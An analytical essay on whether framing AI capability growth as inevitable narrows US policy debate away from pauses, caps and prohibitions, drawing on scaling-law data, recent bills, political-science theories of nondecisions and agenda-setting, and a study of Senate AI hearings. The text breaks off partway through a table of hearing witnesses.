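# How treating AI capability growth as inevitable affects which safety options are debated

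## What is meant by inevitable AI progress, and which limits are at stake

On 25 July 2023, a US Senate subcommittee met to discuss how the law should regulate artificial intelligence. Four months earlier, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, had signed an open letter asking companies to pause training their most powerful models. In the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, spent one sentence on the idea of a pause: "I don't think it's going to happen." He compared the industry to a gold rush with few law enforcers, then turned to training American workers and to foreign rivals. The senators and their witnesses spent far longer on licensing AI companies and testing their models.

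Blumenthal made a forecast and offered no view on whether a pause would be good. Many people who shape AI policy similarly present capability growth, meaning the increase in what the most advanced AI models can do, as something that will happen whatever governments or companies decide. This can be called inevitability framing. If officials accept it, they have little reason to ask whether to slow or stop the growth, and the debate narrows to how to live with the results. People disagree about whether this narrowing has happened, partly because they use "inevitable" for at least three different claims.

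### Three claims in one word

The technical claim is that AI models will become more capable if they are given more computing power. The competitive claim is that if one company declines to build the next model, another will build it. The political claim is that no government will stop AI companies from building it.

Speakers often move between these claims. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the New York Times in 2019 that "Technology happens because it is possible", which moves from the technical claim to the outcome and leaves out everyone who might decide otherwise. The publication Obsolete quotes the line in an essay arguing against the idea. It also reports that the competitive claim is common inside AI companies, where people reason that if they hold back, someone less responsible will go ahead. Blumenthal made a political forecast but gave a competitive reason for it,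 the gold rush.

Each claim can be true while another is false. Even if more computing power does reliably produce better models, it could be false that someone else will always build them, because hardly anyone else can. The essay *On Inevitability* (2026) makes this argument. It counts in effect two companies at the frontier, both in one city, which must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to advance a little further and which hire the same small group of people from each other. That count is low because it omits Google DeepMind, and the essay acknowledges that China is in the race. But even five or six developers would be few enough for a government to identify individually.

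The competitive claim can also hold while the technical one fails. Companies might keep spending on methods that have stopped producing gains, and each would still be right that its rivals will spend too. Competition does not by itself rule out government action, because a law binds every company under it at once, and a company that cannot risk stopping alone might be willing to stop alongside its rivals. But an American law does not bind a Chinese developer, so someone who believes the competitive claim about countries has better grounds for the political claim than someone who believes it only about companies. Even if governments did nothing, a handful of companies might still agree among themselves to hold back.

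*On Inevitability* points out that almost anything becomes inevitable over a long enough period, and suggests attaching a number of years to the word, as in "inevitable within five years" or "within ten". The timeframe matters for policy because someone can be sure that AI will surpass humans eventually and still favour a ten-year delay.

### What scaling laws do and do not predict

The technical claim rests largely on scaling laws, which are formulas relating the resources that go into a model to its performance. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The pretraining loss measures how bad these predictions are, so lower is better. Perplexity, a term common in the recent debate, is the same measurement on a different scale.

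In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, working with OpenAI, found that loss fell smoothly as they used more computing power:

loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Using ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 percent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89), and using a hundred times cuts it by about 21 percent. To halve the loss, a company would need about a million times the computing power (2^20).

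The scaling law predicts that if someone trains a suitably large model on enough data with ten times the computing power, the loss will fall by about a tenth. It does not predict whether the next model will be built, which depends on whether anyone will pay for the chips and whether regulators will allow the training run. The law also predicts only loss, and the relationship between lower loss and useful ability is less predictable.

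The 2020 figures are out of date, and the recent pace is much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss for 13 models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The loss was measured on a sample of OpenAI's code held out of training. Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, then fitted a line with one bend to the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

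Other measures also show rapid growth, though they do not all speed up at the same point. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* summarises METR's revised estimate that the length of task a model can complete doubles about every three and a half months, or grows roughly tenfold in a year. The earlier estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about threefold growth in a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dates an acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, but it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not been training for. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers noted in December that two broader indices of capability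 show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss data. The researchers tentatively explain this by differences in how much use models make of longer outputs.

Whether the growth was inevitable depends partly on why the loss suddenly fell. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and caught up by applying two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's numbers fit this account. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss although they came out almost three years apart. The post also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which the post's writer doubts but does not rule out. If gw is right, the curve stayed almost flat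 for years at one of the world's richest AI companies, during a race, and fell only once the company had solved its technical problems and run larger training jobs. We would expect this pattern from an if-then law whose condition was not met during those years.

Capability still rose in those years. OpenAI's models GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good results. When one route stalled, the company made progress by another, and a limit on a single quantity could cause the same kind of shift.

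### The options, from weakest to strongest

Disclosure and testing rules require companies to report on the growth of AI capabilities without limiting it. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed a bill of this kind, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026, and have since revised it. The bill covered frontier developers, the companies building the most capable models of their time. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill as first proposed would have required them to publish model cards, which describe a model and its testing, keep a framework for managing risk, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. A company could meet all of these requirements and still train a larger model.

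A government could go further and give itself the power to block releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A rule that applies only at release still allows a company to train a model and use it internally, perhaps to speed up its own research. Such a rule would slow capability growth mainly by making large training runs a riskier investment.

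Pacing, or a slowdown, is a deliberate limit on how fast capabilities grow, without stopping their growth. The best-known proposal is from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) writes that companies must "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models" so that work on preventing harm has time to keep up. He adds that progress would still seem fast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable" but doubts that the industry should police itself, and notes that Amodei's company is currently winning the race.

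A cap is a fixed ceiling, for example on the computing power that may go into one model. The nearest recent proposal is Pachocki's "common limits". Each company would voluntarily adopt a limit based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross it until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Kaplan, now chief science officer at Anthropic, welcomes shared measures but warns in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. Lorica sees two risks in a limit on pretraining. Companies would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own, and they could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train.

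A pause is a temporary stop to training models more powerful than a stated level. The 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months on training any model more powerful than GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time.

Prohibition means a ban on building a whole class of AI systems, either open-ended or until stated conditions are met. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, favours one. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, its researchers Barnett and Scher (2025) call for an eventual "Halt", a worldwide moratorium on frontier AI until the field has justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophe. They think this could take decades. They also propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let governments stop AI development if they chose to. An official could reject a halt today and still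 want the Off Switch, so rejecting one should not count as rejecting the other.

This ordering is rough, since a strict speed limit could restrict AI development more than a generous cap, and a six-month pause might have less effect in the long run than ten years of compulsory approvals.

### Discussed, considered, adopted

Whether inevitability framing has kept these options out of debate depends on which debate is meant. All six have had public discussion, since people have argued for them in print. But many ideas with a following in newspapers and on forums never reach what political scientists call the agenda, the set of problems and options that officials are seriously considering at a given time. Fewer still are adopted, meaning that a government puts them into force.

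An option can stay on the agenda for a long time without being adopted. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the US House of Representatives in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A government can also adopt an option before there is legislation for it. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration was already doing.

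Consideration is the hardest of the three to observe. A committee vote is good evidence of it. A bill that a single member introduces may be a serious attempt to make law or mostly a way of getting attention. Blumenthal's remark is harder still to classify, because it shows that he had heard of a pause but not whether he ever considered one.

There are three main positions on why officials have so often passed over the stronger limits. The first is that assuming AI is inevitable keeps options from being considered. *On Inevitability* argues that people who are convinced AI is coming will not even see preventing it as a possibility. The second is that the assumption fairly describes the competition between companies and between countries, and that officials who set limits aside have understood their situation correctly. The third is that officials heard the case for pauses, caps and slowdowns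 and rejected it on its merits, so talk of inevitability made little difference.

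## How political scientists study options that never come up for decision

Political scientists have argued since the early 1960s about how to tell an option that officials rejected from one that never reached them. The argument began over New Haven, Connecticut. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl of Yale University asked who ran the city and looked for the answer in its decisions on urban redevelopment, public schools and party nominations. He counted a success for anyone whose plan won or who blocked someone else's plan, and a defeat for anyone whose plan failed. He considered the people with the largest share of successes the most influential. Different people were most influential in different areas, so Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city. He also thought its politics were open, because its politicians were so varied and independent that almost any dissatisfied group would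 find one to speak for it.

Anyone who used this method on AI policy would count who won and who lost on bills about licensing, testing and disclosure. The count would leave out a pause that nobody had written into a bill, so supporters of a pause would not be recorded as having lost. Lukes (2005), in *Power*, makes the same criticism of Dahl's study of New Haven. Dahl studied groups that had got a hearing and concluded that any dissatisfied group could get one, but he never examined the groups that had failed.

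Baldwin defends Dahl in *The Faces of Power Revisited*. He points out that Dahl's general definition of power, A getting B to do something that B would not otherwise do, easily covers a person who stops a rival from raising a proposal. Dahl and Charles Lindblom had also discussed control of the agenda in a 1953 book. On Baldwin's reading, the critics attacked one of six working measures of influence in *Who Governs?* as if it were Dahl's whole idea of power. That is a fair defence, but a researcher who counts proposals still needs some other way to learn about the ones nobody made.

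### Nondecisions and anticipated reactions

In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that people exercise power both by winning decisions and by maintaining values and procedures that confine public debate to issues that do not threaten them. When this works best, the threatening issue never comes to a vote, so there is no decision to study.

Bachrach and Baratz took the term "mobilization of bias" from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who wrote in 1960 that "Some issues are organized into politics while others are organized out". They used it for the values, beliefs and procedures that regularly favour some issues and groups over others. Such a bias can be routine. If a committee calls a hearing on how to license new AI models, a witness who thinks that companies should not build them has to start by raising a question outside the hearing's topic.

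A nondecision is the exclusion of an issue or option before it comes up for a decision. If a committee never debates a cap on computing power because everyone assumes it is out of the question, that is a nondecision, whereas debating the cap and voting it down is a decision. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, list what can produce a nondecision: a community's dominant values, its accepted rules, the existing power relations among its groups, and force, alone or in combination. Nobody has to intend the result. Their 1962 article had already allowed that people might dominate a city without being conscious of it, because no one has ever seriously challenged them.

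A nondecision can arise through anticipated reactions, when people hold back a proposal because they expect others to reject it or punish them for it. Bachrach and Baratz took an example from a study of a small rural town, given the pseudonym Springdale. The town's school administrators had grievances, but they knew that rural values prevailed, that the town settled everything by unanimous vote, and that few professionals held leading posts. They therefore kept quiet, so nobody had to rule against them.

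It is hard to tell from outside why a group never objects to a policy. New Haven's mayor, Richard Lee, had a Citizens Action Commission of prominent residents to back his redevelopment plans. The commission neither made proposals nor vetoed Lee's, which Dahl took as a sign that it had little power. Bachrach and Baratz replied that it might just as well have been so powerful that Lee "ventured nothing it would find worth quarreling with". Wolfinger, who had watched Lee at work, answered in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics* (1971) with evidence from beyond the record of votes. Residents had come to see the commission as under the mayor's control. By one measure of federal renewal grants in 1966, New Haven had about $790 per resident, compared with an average of about $54 for all cities. A mayor that active does not seem intimidated, though the total doesn't show which projects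 Lee never dared to suggest.

Powerful people hold back too. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle in which most of the city's leading businessmen favoured a "right-to-work" law, which would have barred employers from requiring union membership, but were afraid to say so in public. The measure failed. In Springdale, the village board sometimes gave way to a residents' club because it feared the club's members would run rival candidates. So when someone holds back a proposal, we learn that they feared somebody's reaction, but not that an elite is in charge.

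The forecast that no government will stop AI companies can give officials who believe it a reason not to propose a slowdown, even if they want one, because they expect colleagues to dismiss the idea. If enough officials reason this way, the forecast comes true without anyone having opposed a slowdown. They could also all be wrong about how their colleagues would react. Bachrach and Baratz use the term "rule of misanticipated reactions" for cases in which one person grudgingly goes along with what he thinks another wants, and later finds he misread him.

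### Whether a shared belief counts as power

Bachrach and Baratz define power much more strictly than we do in ordinary speech, where we might say that a belief in inevitability has power over officials. Under their definition, A has power over B only if the two are in conflict over values or a course of action and B complies because he fears that A will take away something he values more than what he would gain by refusing. In their example, an armed sentry orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he believes soldiers should obey sentries, the sentry has not exercised power over him, since the man would have stopped for an unarmed sentry too.

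Suppose that four senators all decline to propose a pause in AI development. The first fears that AI companies will pay for an opponent's campaign. The second has studied the argument that foreign developers would continue anyway and finds it sound. The third doubts that argument but follows colleagues she respects. The fourth has picked up the common view without noticing that there was anything to decide. Bachrach and Baratz would call the first case power, the second authority, the third influence and the fourth manipulation. They classify the residents of an imaginary Southern town under a desegregation order in much the same way. Although only the first senator has yielded to power in their sense, the public record shows no proposal from any of the four.

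A shared belief in inevitability therefore usually doesn't count as power under Bachrach and Baratz's definition, because nobody has threatened anybody. It can still produce a nondecision, since they count dominant values as a possible cause alongside power. But they require some kind of conflict. Their 1970 book *Power and Poverty*, which Lukes quotes at length, holds that where nobody has a grievance, open or hidden, an observer must presume that people agree. The AI debate easily meets the requirement of conflict, because thousands of people signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause.

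An official may stay silent about a measure because he expects Congress to laugh at it, or because he thinks it would fail even if Congress passed it, since China would build the model anyway. In either case he might say that AI progress is inevitable. But only the official who fears ridicule fits the pattern of the Springdale schoolmen, because he is anticipating a reaction to his proposal.

### Lukes and the shaping of wants

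Bachrach and Baratz looked for people who had a grievance and could not get a hearing for it. Lukes, a political sociologist, argued in 1974 that this search was too narrow, because people may have no grievance if others have shaped what they want. He calls this shaping of wants the third dimension of power, after winning decisions and controlling the agenda. In his account, people may accept the existing order because no alternative occurs to them or because they see it as natural and unchangeable.

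That comes close to describing inevitability framing, which requires neither a threat nor an open quarrel. A legislator who thinks the growth of AI capability is beyond anyone's control never comes to want a cap, so nobody has to suppress that wish.

Evidence for this kind of power is harder to find. Lukes borrows an example from the economist Amartya Sen. In a survey in 1944, the year after the great Bengal famine, only 2.5 percent of widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, against 48.5 percent of widowers, although the women were markedly worse off in health and nutrition. The gap suggests that people can get so used to hardship that they no longer report it. It does not show who, if anyone, taught the widows to see their lives that way, and some of them may have been unwilling to complain to a stranger.

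The philosopher Jon Elster similarly objected to Lukes that resignation may suit rulers, but this does not prove that they produced it. People often talk themselves out of wanting what they cannot have. Lukes agrees that a claim of manipulation needs evidence, but denies that power has to be deliberate. AI companies stand to gain when officials regard capability growth as unstoppable, but that alone does not show that the companies spread the belief, or that they spread it for that reason. Many people who repeat it may simply think it is true.

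James Scott, who studied slaves, serfs and peasants, doubted that the powerless are often fooled. He rejected the theory that ideology in such societies works by driving people's hopes "into the realm of the impossible". Subordinate people flattered their masters in public but in private imagined the social order turned upside down. They also rebelled fairly often and almost always lost, so any illusions they had were hopeful ones. Lukes replies that Scott drew his cases mainly from openly brutal societies, where people are perhaps least likely to be taken in. This seems right, but Scott's caution about treating public statements as evidence of belief also applies to legislatures. A senator who calls a pause unrealistic at a hearing may believe it, or may think it prudent to say so.

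AI capability growth might in fact be inevitable. Lukes addresses this possibility using the sociologist C. Wright Mills's distinction between fate and power. For Mills, an event is a matter of fate when it is beyond the control of any group compact enough to identify, powerful enough to decide the outcome, and able to foresee the consequences. If such a group exists, we can hold its members responsible. Frontier developers are few and easy to name, and their leaders discuss the consequences in public. Those who think competition leaves the companies no choice dispute the remaining condition, that any of them could change the outcome. Lukes would answer that a group has power if its members could have acted differently together. Showing that each company was powerless alone therefore does not show that the outcome was fate.

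### Clean air in Gary and East Chicago

Lukes argues that anyone who claims this kind of power was at work must give grounds for thinking that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and must identify the mechanism that prevented it. His example of how to do this is a study of air pollution.

In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson asked why some American cities had made a political issue of dirty air much later than others. Differences in pollution and population make-up did not fully explain the delay. According to Lukes's summary, Crenson then compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana with similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago acted to control its pollution in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. Gary had a strong party organisation and depended on a single company, U.S. Steel, which had built the city. East Chicago had several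 steel companies and no strong party organisation when it passed its law.

In Crenson's account, U.S. Steel delayed action on pollution in Gary while doing almost nothing. For a long time, its reputation for power kept people from raising the issue. When activists did raise it, they could not get the company to take a position. One of them recalled that executives would nod, agree that pollution was terrible, and leave it there. "If only there had been a fight," he said, "then something might have been accomplished!" The issue finally emerged largely because of the threat of state or federal intervention. Crenson argued that even then, the company influenced what went into the law without taking any action on it.

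Because the two cities differed in two ways, Crenson could not tell from them alone which difference mattered, so he turned to interviews with political leaders in 51 cities. Pollution tended to be less likely to become a political issue where industry had a reputation for power, and also where industry kept silent about it. Strong party organisations generally held the issue back too, because clean air gave them few specific favours to hand out. But where industry had a reputation for power, a strong party improved the issue's chances, because party leaders wanted influence with industry. If that pattern held in Gary, its party organisation should have helped the campaign for clean air, which makes U.S. Steel the more likely cause of the delay.

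Crenson also found that local leaders tended to ignore dirty air where they were concerned with business and industrial development. One issue can crowd out another even when no one thinks the neglected problem is insoluble. If the same is true of AI, legislators preoccupied with attracting investment might never discuss a cap, whether or not they believed capability growth was inevitable.

The Gary story is weakest in its claim about what residents would have chosen. Lukes thinks it more than plausible that they would have preferred not to breathe poison, provided that cleaner air did not mean losing their jobs. For Baldwin, that proviso "goes to the heart of the matter". A steelworker might knowingly put up with smoke for the sake of a wage, and the residents' silence would then reflect a trade-off rather than domination. Lukes conceded in 2005 that he had wrongly treated people's interests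 as if they never conflicted. East Chicago gives Crenson some support, since its steelworkers presumably faced a similar trade-off and their city acted anyway. But a worker in a town with several steel companies may have had less to fear from any one of them closing.

Debnam (1975) made a different criticism in *Nondecisions and Power*. He admired Crenson's ingenuity but thought the survey had turned 51 cities into "little more than statistical artifacts", so that the reader learned little about how power worked in any of them. The detailed account of Gary partly meets this objection. Crenson needed that account to suggest a mechanism and the survey to show that the pattern was not limited to one town.

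### From public concern to a workable proposal

Crenson asked why an issue never came up. AI is already widely discussed, so for AI policy we need to know how some possible responses to a prominent issue can be missing from the debate.

Roger Cobb and Charles Elder, in *Participation in American Politics* (1972), distinguished two agendas. The public agenda, which they called systemic, consists of the issues that people generally think deserve attention and fall within the government's authority. The official agenda is the narrower list of issues that decision-makers have explicitly taken up. An issue reaches the public agenda when many people know about it, think something must be done, and regard it as the government's business. Someone who believes AI progress is inevitable may be aware of the danger and alarmed by it, but still see no point in asking the government to stop that progress.

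John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) examines how officials come to consider particular responses, drawing on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s. Kingdon distinguished the subjects on the agenda from the alternatives that officials seriously consider for dealing with them. The distinction matters for AI because regulation can be near the top of the agenda in a year when no official seriously considers a pause.

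Kingdon described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong, perhaps because of a disaster or a change in a statistic. In the policy stream, specialists such as congressional staff, academics and analysts propose, criticise and combine ideas. In the politics stream, elections, the public mood and pressure from organised groups change what leaders are willing to do. Major change is most likely when the three come together, as after a crisis or a change of government. Kingdon called such a moment a policy window. These windows close quickly, so advocates without a proposal ready usually miss them.

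Kingdon found that specialists keep working on a proposal only if they think it is technically feasible, compatible with their values, and likely to survive later constraints such as the budget and the reactions of politicians and the public. Much of this selection happens before any elected official sees a list of options, and belief in inevitability would probably have the most effect at this stage. A congressional aide who is sure that companies or foreign rivals will always get round a cap on the computing power used to train AI is unlikely to spend a month drafting one. If other specialists feel the same, nobody works out how to measure the computing power in a training run or how to verify that others are keeping to an agreed limit. When a crisis comes, officials can then truthfully say that no workable cap is available, although part of the reason is that specialists assumed a cap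 was impossible and did not try to develop one.

Specialists also need to weed out proposals, and most of those they discard probably deserve it. Dropping a cap early saves everyone's time if it would fail. Evidence that specialists thought a limit infeasible therefore supports the charge of suppression only if they reached that view without looking into it carefully. Specialists can also later reconsider an idea they rejected. Kingdon described advocates who spent years "softening up" other specialists to an unfamiliar idea. But he was studying two long-established fields, and AI policy is so new that specialists have had little time to return to ideas they dropped.

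### How to observe what did not happen

Critics have asked from the start how anyone could study a nondecision. In a passage that Lukes quotes, Nelson Polsby, a student of Dahl's, argued that every event has infinitely many alternatives that did not occur, so a researcher needs some way to choose which of them matter. Polsby was willing to count an outcome that a significant number of people in the community had wanted and not got, but not one that an outside observer thought they ought to have wanted.

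Richard Merelman, in a 1968 article that labelled Bachrach and Baratz "neo-elitists", argued that their approach could not be tested, because someone convinced that an elite rules can explain its victories as power and its defeats as matters it did not care about. Wolfinger added that much of the necessary data would be difficult or impossible to collect. If a theory predicts that people left to themselves would demand some reform, and they do not, then either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and Wolfinger saw no way to tell which.

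Wolfinger also sharply criticized how broad the concept had become. In *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz redefined a nondecision as "a decision that results in suppression or thwarting" of a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. He objected that, under this definition, a decision-maker commits a nondecision every time he wins. Their study of Baltimore even counted a business association's warm support for racial integration as a nondecision, on the grounds that it helped keep moderate and militant Black residents apart. Because the term covers both opposing and supporting a reform, it does little to help explain why the reform failed.

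Debnam distinguished covert control, in which particular people deliberately keep an issue out, from a mobilization of bias, which can work against an issue without anyone directing it. He thought that the two had been confused and that the ordinary study of decisions could handle both. The distinction is worth keeping for AI because a lobbyist who persuades a committee chairman to drop a hearing on caps may leave similar evidence to a committee whose members all think caps are pointless.

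In 1963 Bachrach and Baratz conceded that nobody can see a nondecision, but replied that a researcher can see the unresolved grievance and the values and rules that stand in its way, and so can study the effect of one on the other. By 1970 they were insisting that nondecisions are themselves decisions. This gave researchers something more definite to look for, but it also narrowed the theory, since people who exclude an option without realising it have not obviously decided anything. In *Power and Its Two Faces Revisited* (1975), they accused Debnam of contradicting himself by holding both that ordinary methods could observe such acts and that the acts were nonevents nobody could observe. They also conceded that they had probably defined people's interests too narrowly to deal with cases where no one dissents, and pointed to Crenson and Lukes for a way forward.

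Lukes replied that power may have been exercised even when this is hard to prove. He suggested watching how people behave when control over them loosens, as it did in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when they get a chance to escape it. Many Indians whom the caste system treated as untouchable converted to religions that preached equality, which suggests that they had never fully accepted their place in it. Such evidence is indirect, and Lukes admits that it will never be conclusive.

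The critics were right that the concept had become too broad. Their objection that wishes can't be observed is weaker for AI, because the people who wanted a pause said so in writing. But Wolfinger's problem remains, since an option can go undebated for different reasons that are hard to tell apart.

### Four tests

Anyone who claims that belief in inevitability kept a limit on AI off the agenda should be able to answer the critics' main objections, and four tests cover most of what that requires.

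1. Someone wanted the option. This is Polsby's condition, and it requires identifiable people who asked for the limit at the time. It applies to each limit separately, since someone who asked for a six-month pause did not thereby ask for a prohibition.

2. A researcher can trace the barrier. There should be some point at which the option dropped out, such as a witness list with no one to argue for it or a draft from which an aide removed it. Senator Blumenthal's one-sentence dismissal of a pause in 2023 may mark such a point, though it cannot show what other senators thought. Silence alone is not enough, because it fits too many explanations.

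3. The barrier was belief in inevitability and not the option's merits. This is difficult to establish because whether a limit would work is part of its merits. It helps to ask whether an official would have wanted the limit if it had been achievable. Someone who would refuse a slowdown even if every country joined in objects to the slowdown itself. Someone who would welcome it on those terms, but is sure that they will never come about, is holding back because of the belief. Whether that belief is correct is a further question, since a true belief can keep an option off the agenda as effectively as a false one. Asking officials directly may not settle the matter. Bachrach and Baratz themselves expected such questions to be of little use, because people may be unaware of what they excluded or may want to hide it. Private memos written at the time would be better evidence.

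4. In a comparable case without that belief, the option got a hearing. Crenson could say something about Gary because East Chicago was next door. For AI, the comparison might be with another country, another dangerous technology, or the same legislature before and after its members changed their minds. None of these is likely to match as closely as two neighbouring steel cities, and no one can assemble 51 separate AI industries. Comparisons over time have a further difficulty, because AI models become more capable in the meantime. Legislators who start discussing a cap may have stopped believing that growth is inevitable, or they may believe it as firmly as ever and have become more frightened.

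## The case that talk of inevitability has kept limits off the agenda

People who think that belief in inevitability suppresses options argue that a few people at a handful of companies choose to build more capable AI and could decide otherwise. But those few people tell legislators that the technology will arrive whatever anyone does. In the critics' view, legislators rely on them to explain AI, so they accept this premise along with the technical facts. A proposal to slow or stop capability growth then sounds naive, and nobody has to argue against it. Legislators move on to labels, audits and licences, and can sincerely believe that they have covered the options.

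The most direct attempt to show this effect is Leach's (2026) *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, a study of six US Senate hearings. Leach concluded that belief in inevitability led the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, to treat a pause as impossible even though he knew that experts had asked for one. Leach adds that legislators might welcome the belief because, if nobody can change the course of AI, Congress need not take on the hard job of trying.

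### An old idea about technology

Leach's argument belongs to a long debate about technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to adapt. In a 1980 essay, the political theorist Langdon Winner described a dispute over a tomato-harvesting machine that University of California researchers had developed. As Leach retells it, the machine was expensive and suited large farms, and its spread eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs in the tomato industry. An organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on something that benefited a few private interests. Many people saw these critics as enemies of progress, so their complaint never got proper consideration.

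Winner also argued that people are freest to choose when they first introduce a technology, because investment and habit later fix the choice in place. This is why critics of inevitability talk care about early debates. Suppose a government never discusses a cap while AI companies are small. Ten years later, pension funds, power stations and many jobs may depend on continued growth, and the claim that nobody can stop it will be much closer to the truth.

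The management scholar Paul Leonardi describes a "discourse of inevitability" in which managers present a change they have chosen as one the technology requires. Staff can then discuss how to adapt, but hardly whether to make the change.

Other critics say that talk of inevitability benefits AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argues in its 2025 report *Artificial Power* that the promise of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) helps companies dismiss objections about energy, labour and monopoly. James O'Sullivan, writing in the magazine Noema, extends the point to predictions of doom. Warnings that superintelligence may destroy humanity and promises that it will bring abundance both assume it is coming. Both leave its builders at the centre of the response, and people who accept the assumption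 stop asking whether anyone should build it.

These arguments explain why a company might want the public to believe in inevitability, but, as Elster's objection to Lukes implies, they can't show that companies produced the belief. The same companies may also gain from quite different beliefs. At the first of the Senate hearings, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for a licensing agency, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, warned that such rules could shut out small companies while large ones complied easily. If OpenAI could profit with or without regulation, we can infer little from its interests about which belief it would spread.

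### Three beliefs in six hearings

A subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held the hearings, a series on "Oversight of AI," in 2023 and 2024. Twenty-one people testified, and the recordings total about 15 hours. Leach first listed the witnesses and their affiliations, then grouped passages of testimony, mostly about three lines long, into themes. For the first round of coding, Leach drew on Lukes's idea that power can shape what people want and on Winner's essay.

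Leach found three beliefs that company witnesses often voiced and senators took up. The first is that AI will bring enormous benefits, and the second is that its development is unavoidable. The third, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", is that American companies are building technology that carries American values and that the country must keep its lead. Someone who holds all three will think that a limit on AI would sacrifice benefits, fail to stop development and help China.

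William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, made the plainest statement of inevitability when he testified on 12 September 2023 (Miller, 2023, in *Transcript*). He told the senators that "The AI genie is already out of the bottle." His reason was that anyone can read the published algorithms and send the software around the world. This is a good argument about programs that already exist, but it does not cover the next frontier model, which only a few companies could afford to train, as Altman had told the subcommittee in May.

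Senator Cory Booker had also used the genie image in May. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he said that "there's no way to stop this moving forward" and then, "with that understanding", asked Marcus what sort of agency Congress should create. That premise narrowed the question. Marcus did not entirely accept the premise. He replied that there were "more genies yet to come, from more bottles", such as machines that can improve themselves, and that we might never want to build some of them. But he then answered the question about agencies.

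Leach's reading of Altman is less convincing. Altman contrasted releasing AI gradually, so that people have time to understand it, with building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once". Leach calls this a false choice that takes the technology's existence for granted, but acknowledges that Altman never said AI was inevitable. In the transcript, Altman is answering Senator Chris Coons's question about how OpenAI decides that a model is safe enough to release. A company head explaining a release strategy will naturally assume that there is something to release, so we can't infer much from his answer about whether he thought governments could prevent the technology from being built.

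Leach also points out a tension in the industry's case: witnesses presented AI as unstoppable, yet so fragile that anything beyond light regulation might stifle it. This criticism is fair when someone makes both claims about AI in general. But the claims are consistent if AI is unstoppable worldwide and only America's lead is fragile. Altman argued roughly this when he told Senator Peter Welch that one danger of a new agency was that it might slow American industry enough for "China or somebody else" to move faster.

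The study gives examples of each belief but no counts, so a reader can't tell how often people voiced it or disagreed with it. Leach mentions no second coder. Leach also looked from the start for beliefs that rested on older visions of progress or on the industry's idea of the public interest, and so was likely to find some. The quotations are still real, but they may not be typical.

It is also hard to establish that senators got these beliefs from the witnesses. Leach observes that Altman spoke of curing cancer as something AI might one day help with, whereas Blumenthal later listed it among AI's productive uses without expressing any doubt. But Blumenthal had already mentioned "the promises of curing cancer" in his opening statement in May, before Altman or any other witness testified. He may have picked up the idea from newspapers or in private meetings with company leaders, which he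 mentioned at the same hearing.

### Who testified

Leach writes that witnesses "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry" and that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants. But the study's appendix lists 21 people, and the number from industry depends on how one counts those with more than one affiliation.

| Hearing | Technology industry only | Partly or formerly industry | Others |
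|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Principles for regulation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Legislating on AI | 2 | 0 | 1 |
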